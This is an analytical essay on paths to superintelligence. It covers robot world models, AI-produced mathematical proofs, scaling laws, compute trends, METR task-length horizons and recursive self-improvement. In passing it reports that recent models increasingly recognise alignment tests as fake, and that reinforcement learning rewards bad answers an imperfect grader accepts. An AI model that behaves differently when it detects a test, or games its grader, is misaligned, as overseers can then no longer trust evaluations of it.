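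In two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data, V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement and was sensitive to the position of the camera. Its 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, had a grasping success rate 20 percentage points higher. So the method works and needs little robot data, but moving a cup is far from the general intelligence LeCun hopes to build on it.

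The claim that text cannot produce a world model has less support. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity came to represent which player held each square, and when they altered that representation, its choice of moves changed to match. But world models learned this way can be brittle. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. Its directions were almost always valid, but the map they implied contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

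The false theories that GPT-5.5 formed in ARC-AGI-3 look like the same weakness. A few months later, Astra's notes contained explicit world models accurate enough to plan with, and one community entry on ARC Prize's list solved all the public games by having a model write its theory as a working program and try to prove it wrong. Unlike a kitchen, these game worlds are simple and fully visible.

Language models have also begun to do well on tests that involve robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores from an early version of a test of how well models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75, and the testers are already adding harder tasks. These results show that a system with a language model at its core can plan physical tasks. They do not refute LeCun's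 claim about text alone, because the leading models also process images.

Learning to move still requires other data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence took a network that had learned from images and text on the web and trained it further on robot recordings. The robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not reliably. This is what we would expect if developers could add physical skill to present models. LeCun's case for a different foundation would be much stronger if a JEPA system and a language-based one learned from the same recordings and the JEPA system learned faster. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo hints in that direction, but the two had very different training data, and Octo was small even by 2025 standards.

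## Results on unsolved problems

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so solving one tests the claim that a model trained on human text can never go beyond what people already know. ARC-AGI cannot test this claim, because the designers of its puzzles and games already know the answers.

### The case for a cap

In pretraining, a network does best when its probabilities match what people write, mistakes included. Suppose 90% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one. A network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one has an average error of 0.33. Reversing those probabilities raises the average error to 2.08, so training pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

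A careful defender of the cap will concede that such a model can outdo any individual. It was trained on more text than anyone has read, so it can apply a statistician's method to a chemist's problem when no person knows both. The defender argues that the cap applies to discoveries, because the training data contains neither a proof that nobody has found nor the countless false proofs that look just like it, and text alone gives the model no basis for choosing the true one.

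Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes down a large number followed by its prime factors may have started with the primes and multiplied them. To predict the factors, a model has to factor the number, which is far harder. So pretraining can reward abilities beyond human level, although training may never produce them.

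Reinforcement learning provides a better reply, because a checker can score a model's attempts without needing a human answer. Suppose a model attempts a proof 1,000 times and two attempts pass. Training makes the reasoning in those two more likely, even if no one has written anything like it, and 20 of the next 1,000 attempts may pass.

This only works if the model succeeds occasionally. If each attempt has a probability *p* of passing, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

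1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million, and the model almost certainly gets no reward to learn from. A weaker version of the cap therefore still holds. Developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve, and enough steps of intermediate difficulty between those and the hard ones.

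### From Go to proof checkers

DeepMind showed that this process can surpass human skill in the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between people, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo calculated that the chance of a person choosing its most famous move was about 1 in 10,000.

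Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, trained without human games. In each position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search program looked ahead from those moves and usually found a better one than the network's first choice. The network was then trained to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, as determined by the rules of the game, which improved the next search. AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

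DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games for comparison. This network predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. In Go, imitating humans limited how well a network could play, and training on reward removed that limit.

Mathematics is harder to treat as a game. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while a step in a proof can introduce any new idea. Every game of Go also has a winner, but a model may learn nothing from a thousand failed proofs. Pretraining on human mathematics helps by making the first successes common enough to learn from.

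Proof checkers such as Lean, the most widely used, can supply the score. A mathematician states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes the proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that people must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be easy, since a statement may take a few lines even when its proof takes millions. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with AlphaZero's approach. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

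Models can also find proofs without using formal checking to guide the search. A three-person team at OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 by using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for ten research results announced in August 2026, the model found the arguments first and then translated them into Lean, which certified them.

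### What 4,000 problems produced

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks.

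On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all produced by an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The release is more informative than an isolated success because OpenAI also disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. This table is based on percentages from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

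| | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases only | About 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean by October 10 | About 156 | 4% |

By November, the share of results with checkable proof code had risen from 42% to about 45%, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. By their count, only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

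Nobody had solved any of these problems before, so a success rate of 9% is better than it would be in an exam. The model's successes are therefore a selection from many more attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, all the attempts together cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per success.

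One of the model's papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are solutions connected with the prime numbers, cannot lie in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been looking for them. OpenAI produced this proof outside its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computation than the results above.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The same release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which a solver colours every point in a network. Each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other.

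Each of three points, A, B and C, gets one of three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2 in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. The rules are that B must be one step after A, C one step after B, and A one step after C. Colouring A 0, B 1 and C 2 satisfies all three. If the last rule instead requires A to be two steps after C, starting from A = 0 and following the rules leads back to A = 1, so no colouring can satisfy more than two of the three.

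When all the rules can be satisfied at the same time, a computer can quickly find a solution by trying each colour for one point and following the links. Khot's conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where nearly all the rules can be satisfied at the same time from one where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that the problem stays extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

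The conjecture matters because it implies limits on many practical problems. One is Max-Cut, where the aim is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area usually replace each colour with a string of bits, called a code, and test the string by reading a few of its bits. The standard "long code" has one bit for each set of colours, which records whether the encoded colour is in that set. The string therefore has 2³ = 8 bits for three colours and more than a million for 20. A noise test checks whether the bits for two slightly different sets agree, as they usually do if the string encodes a single colour.

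Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's paper the night it came out. Aaronson published her messages to him in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and builds it recursively. This code differs from both the long code and the more compact "short code" that specialists use. She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. OpenAI's model also found proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, including the one for Max-Cut, that don't rely on the conjecture.

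This is good evidence against the cap, because the central construction came from the model and surprised one of the people best placed to recognise it. However, human researchers had already supplied the conjecture, the strategy of testing codes and, in 2018, a proof of a weaker version. Quanta Magazine describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the AI proof in September and rushed out a milestone result of their own.

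### Discoveries that contradicted the experts

Some of the results went against what specialists believed. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ operations by the method taught in school. Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent below 3 in the late 1960s, and computer scientists have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, which they call ω. In October, OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4. For *n* = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that method takes about 5.6 million operations instead of a billion. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

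In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω was 2. He had expected that proving it was larger would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. A system that only reproduced expert opinion would have said that ω was 2. The October release also contained a result on building quantum operations that Aaronson describes as the opposite of what most of his field expected.

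OpenAI's models then disproved two more conjectures. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that, on many-sided shapes in high dimensions, any corner can be reached from any other along a number of edges that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) explains the disproof, which was checked in Lean. In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has been checked in Lean.

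People who believe in the cap can argue that the models recombine human ideas. This seems true of the paper on the zeta function, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians often work this way too. If recombining known ideas can settle questions that specialists couldn't answer for decades, the cap is too high to matter much in mathematics.

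### How much people contributed

A collaboration proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and says that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the central line of the strip that contains them. This limits how irregular the primes can be. OpenAI's October result implied that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis reduces this limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). When *x* is 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

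Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers the next day. The result shows what an expert and a current model can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

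Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another conjecture, that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are almost identical, but only the determinant can be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Two companies solved the same old problem on the same day, which suggests that the ability does not depend on one laboratory's secret.

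People contribute less visibly when a model builds on their published work. In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee of outside experts that accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The complaint is about fairness, but it also affects how much originality the proof demonstrates, because completing a programme that other people have nearly finished shows less originality than starting one.

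In some searches, the best technique is still a human one. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Given two solutions whose coordinates are fractions, a mathematician can usually construct a third by drawing a line through them. The curve's rank is, roughly, how many independent solutions are needed to generate all the rest in this way. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, but they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). A proposed record is easy to check once someone has the curve and its solutions, but easy checking is not enough when good candidates are extremely rare and the model has no better way to choose where to search.

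### Physics, software and proteins

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because of errors in the human solutions. The test provides little evidence about the cap, since experts can do these calculations, but it shows that a current model is reliable on well-defined work in a second theoretical field.

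Software can also be checked, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Genewein and colleagues list two recent examples. AI ported a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and drafted patches for them.

In biology, results have to be checked in a laboratory, which is slower and more expensive. OpenAI had its GPT-6 models design proteins to attach to chosen targets, a first step towards many drugs. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs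 bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

That rate is high enough to be useful. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A drug also has to reach the right tissue and do more good than harm, and finding out whether it does takes years of trials in animals and people.

### Work without a quick answer

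The columnist Gautam Mukunda argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that AI has advanced most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. He contrasts these with curing cancer, where living systems take years to respond to an experiment. He notes that even the Manhattan Project spent only 4% of its budget at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, and 80% on plants that made uranium and plutonium. Mukunda wrote in September 2026, before the largest batch of proofs, but these don't contradict him because they are in mathematics, where he already expected AI to do well.

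The proofs provide some evidence for his view. Lean can check whether an argument is valid, but no tool can automatically check whether a reader will understand it. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. The models also could not explain their Riemann proof clearly. When Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

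There is also no automatic way to check whether a problem is worth working on. People posed the 4,000 problems, and generations of mathematicians had already decided which ones were important. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expects people to keep the creative parts of large projects while AI does most of the technical work, according to Willison (2026). Testing this forecast properly would mean letting models choose their own questions and asking mathematicians some years later which ones had proved fruitful.

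A business can be scored by its profit, but profit arrives slowly and depends partly on luck, and the owner cannot rerun last year with different prices. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold some goods below cost, let people talk it into discounts and lost money. The model was several generations older than today's, so this is weak evidence about late 2026. More recently, AI also fell short on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's own staff.

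Developers may find substitutes for a checker. OpenAI's olympiad team had some success with tasks that are hard to verify, and one model can grade another's work. But unlike the rules of Go, which always determine the winner correctly, a learned grader can be wrong, and reinforcement learning will then reward bad answers that the grader accepts.

### What follows for the three readings

The cap is no longer a good reason to doubt that scaling the present recipe could lead to superintelligence. That recipe already includes reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's August results came from an early version of Astra, which is now an ordinary commercial product. A stronger objection to reading 1 is that developers may run out of tasks that can be scored reliably. Skills learned on checkable problems would then have to carry over to everything else, and the unreadable proofs suggest that they carry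 over only partly.

The results help show what a descendant of current methods would have to add. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on data that systems generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good human data. This is most promising where simulations are accurate, as in games and some engineering. Nobody has an accurate simulation of a patient or a market, but people learn to manage both from a few noisy experiences. A descendant that learned as efficiently would depend much less on having its answers checked.

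Reading 3 has the most support. Current systems can already contribute original ideas to theoretical research, cheaply and in large numbers. Some of the work of finding a successor suits them, because a developer can measure whether a new learning method trains a better network. Deciding which methods deserve an expensive trial is more like choosing research questions.

In parts of mathematics, current systems have arguably reached Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. Many experts had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for over 20 years, and a model solved it first. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an existence proof, but they demonstrate only one ability. Superintelligence would require comparable results in virtually every kind of cognitive work, including medicine, diplomacy and management, where a mistake may take years to show up and nobody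 can attempt the same problem a thousand times.

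## Extrapolating from trends

People who expect superintelligence often argue that AI has improved steadily for years and will keep doing so. They extrapolate trends in the computation developers use, the prediction error of their models, or the length of tasks those models complete. Nobody knows which point on these trends, if any, corresponds to superintelligence, so every forecast must also assume how the measured quantity relates to ability.

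### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of data in its training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

- *L* is the loss, the average prediction error per token on new text.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
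- *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what people write.
- *A* and *B* are constants that set the size of the other two terms.
- *a* and *b* are exponents that set how quickly those terms shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* as 1.69, *A* as 406, *B* as 411, *a* as 0.34 and *b* as 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is about 0.083, the data term 0.163 and the total 1.94. Ten times as many parameters would divide the parameter term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and lower the total by 0.045. The next tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.021. Halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation if a developer divides it between parameters and data in the best way.

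In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have taken over 600,000 training runs. In the corrected fit, *a* is 0.35, *b* is 0.37 and *E* is 1.82, so halving the two shrinking terms takes about 50 times as much computation instead of 90. The correction raised *E* by 0.13, which is more than Chinchilla's whole parameter term. The formula therefore predicts the next, somewhat larger model well, but is much less reliable for estimating how much improvement remains in total.

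### Why lower error does not give a level of ability

No formula converts a model's loss into a list of things it can do. One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 0.01 to 0.9. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0045, and another model could achieve the same reduction by predicting punctuation slightly better.

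Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived during that period, and the loss did not reflect it.

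Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers loss the key measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly agrees. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss is best understood as a measure of the pretrained model, whose eventual capabilities vary a great deal depending on what developers do with it.

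### Effective compute

Other forecasts start from the resources that go into AI. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends of the past decade or longer. Chip improvements give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms reach the same performance with about a third of the computation each year. Together,

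1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

They round this down to 10 a year, so effective compute (computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ in a decade.

Of the three trends, growth in spending is the hardest to sustain. The largest American technology companies spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and equipment in 2025. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $15 trillion in four years, about half of US GDP. If spending grew at this rate for three more years and then stayed level while the other two trends continued, the ten-year factor would be about 50 million, 200 times less than 10¹⁰.

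Genewein and colleagues allow for such doubts. They estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That would make today's best mathematical work available to almost anyone, even if the most capable systems stopped improving.

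The algorithmic factor is also uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below 3. But their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, nearly a hundred million times fewer than GPT-6 Astra's training used, and some improvements may help only in large models.

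Predicting how capable AI systems will become requires knowing how their ability depends on effective compute, as well as how fast effective compute will grow. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress, whereas if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Cotra's biological anchors were one attempt to estimate this relationship, and Genewein and colleagues leave the question open.

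### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki's November 2026 article gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that had been kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each time resources are multiplied by the same factor, the loss falls by less than it did the time before.

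Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. In 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which can alter the average error per token. This change might distort the slow early part of the record, but it would not explain a bend in 2026.

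The forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, in a model finished around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and then use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits, and gw thinks METR should have included this explanation in its report.

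If gw is right, the recent rate is temporary, and a forecaster should extend something close to the average over all four years. The loss fell by roughly 0.19 in that time, or about 0.047 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fast rate should continue after OpenAI has caught up. The next few models will help to distinguish between the two explanations.

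The trend in loss also changed more sharply than trends in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number, and a similar index used by METR show no matching break. In a research note from December 5, which had less review than its full reports, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most tests let a model reason at length. A model that predicted each token much better but gained less from a long chain of thought would therefore show a large fall in loss but an ordinary rise in ability.

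### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have the model attempt all of them, and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve amounts to

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*s*.

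Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *s* determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 40 hours and *s* is 1, the odds of success on a 10-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it.

METR's original dataset showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The newest report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026) says that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours after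 one year and 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, after the second. With the old seven-month doubling, it would reach only about 130 hours after one year.

The time horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given task length by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the growth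 rate as well.

Whether the tasks resemble real work matters more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The inferred horizon for the best model of September 1 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

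Part of Naam's gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours. If METR's 40-hour figure refers to a 50% success rate, the formula above with *s* = 1 gives 10 hours at 80%, not 26.7. But 10 hours is still 50 times 12 minutes, and a constant gap of that size would delay the forecasts by about 20 months. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the delay is growing too.

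Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A system that completes nearly half of those tasks but reaches 80% success only on 12-minute tasks fails many short ones. These failures limit how much work people can hand over, because somebody has to check the results.

### Obstacles and replies

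Training text is running short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, plausibly between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is only about eight times what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Making the best use of four times as much computing takes roughly twice as much data, so if computing budgets grow fourfold each year, the supply would last about three years beyond Qwen3.

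Developers can stretch the supply of training text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text help nearly as much as new text, which would extend the supply by about two years. Models can also generate data by attempting tasks, as Genewein and colleagues suggest. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, counter that reliable evidence about which generated text is true is scarce. Their objection is weak in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean supplies that evidence, but strong in medicine or management.

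Scaling reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only once, while in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. Ord examined charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models and found that a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of answering raised scores about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in computation for reinforcement learning. Developers could make increases that large without adding much to total training computation when reinforcement learning was a small part of it, but reinforcement learning now uses about as much computation as pretraining. At fourfold growth a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take nearly seven years.

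Ord's estimate comes from one developer's early models on a narrow range of problems, and better training methods could improve the exchange rate. The spending has sped up progress, but unevenly. Epoch AI compared four measures and found that three accelerated at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

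Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against a related worry, that models complete longer tasks only because developers spend ever more computation on each attempt. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of an attempt doubles faster than the time horizon. Once a model can do something, the cost of doing it also falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has dropped 5- to 13-fold a year.

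Electricity and chips set a firmer limit. The 1.1-gigawatt data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, two and a half times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training run used. Performing 100 times as many operations in the same period would need 110 gigawatts with the same chips, more than a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. If operations per watt rose by 40% a year, the requirement would fall to about 20 gigawatts after five years, which developers could spread over several sites. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is about 200 times the size of Astra's, so training runs could still grow this decade, but most of a 10¹⁰-fold rise in effective compute would have to come from something other than more physical computation.

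Developers also need reliable tests, because training rewards whatever the tests measure. One entry in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automated tests. Another found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often by detecting that a situation looks fake.

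Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, propose training agents in commercial systems that confirm outcomes, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They point out that if each step of a six-step job works 90% of the time, the agent completes the job only 53% of the time, so the environment has to be reliable as well as the model. Their proposal suits purchasing and logistics, but it helps much less with judging a scientific theory, because no outside system confirms the answer promptly.

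### When improvement feeds on itself

All these extrapolations assume that people do the research. If AI systems do more of it, they may find better training methods, which would produce systems that can find still better methods. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the mechanism behind reading 3, since the better methods could include a successor that works on different principles.

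Whether the loop accelerates depends on a race between growing research effort and harder problems. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability adds *e* doublings of total research effort, and that the next doubling of ability requires *d* more doublings of effort than the last one did. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*d* − *e*).

The table starts with a doubling that takes a year and sets *d* at 0.8.

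| *e* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Takes 13% less time | 5.8 years |
| 0.8 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 0.6 | Takes 15% more time | 20 years |

In the top row, the gaps shrink so fast that the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to bend the curve into an S shape long before that point, but nobody knows where the bend would come. In the bottom row, progress slows even though the AI improves every time.

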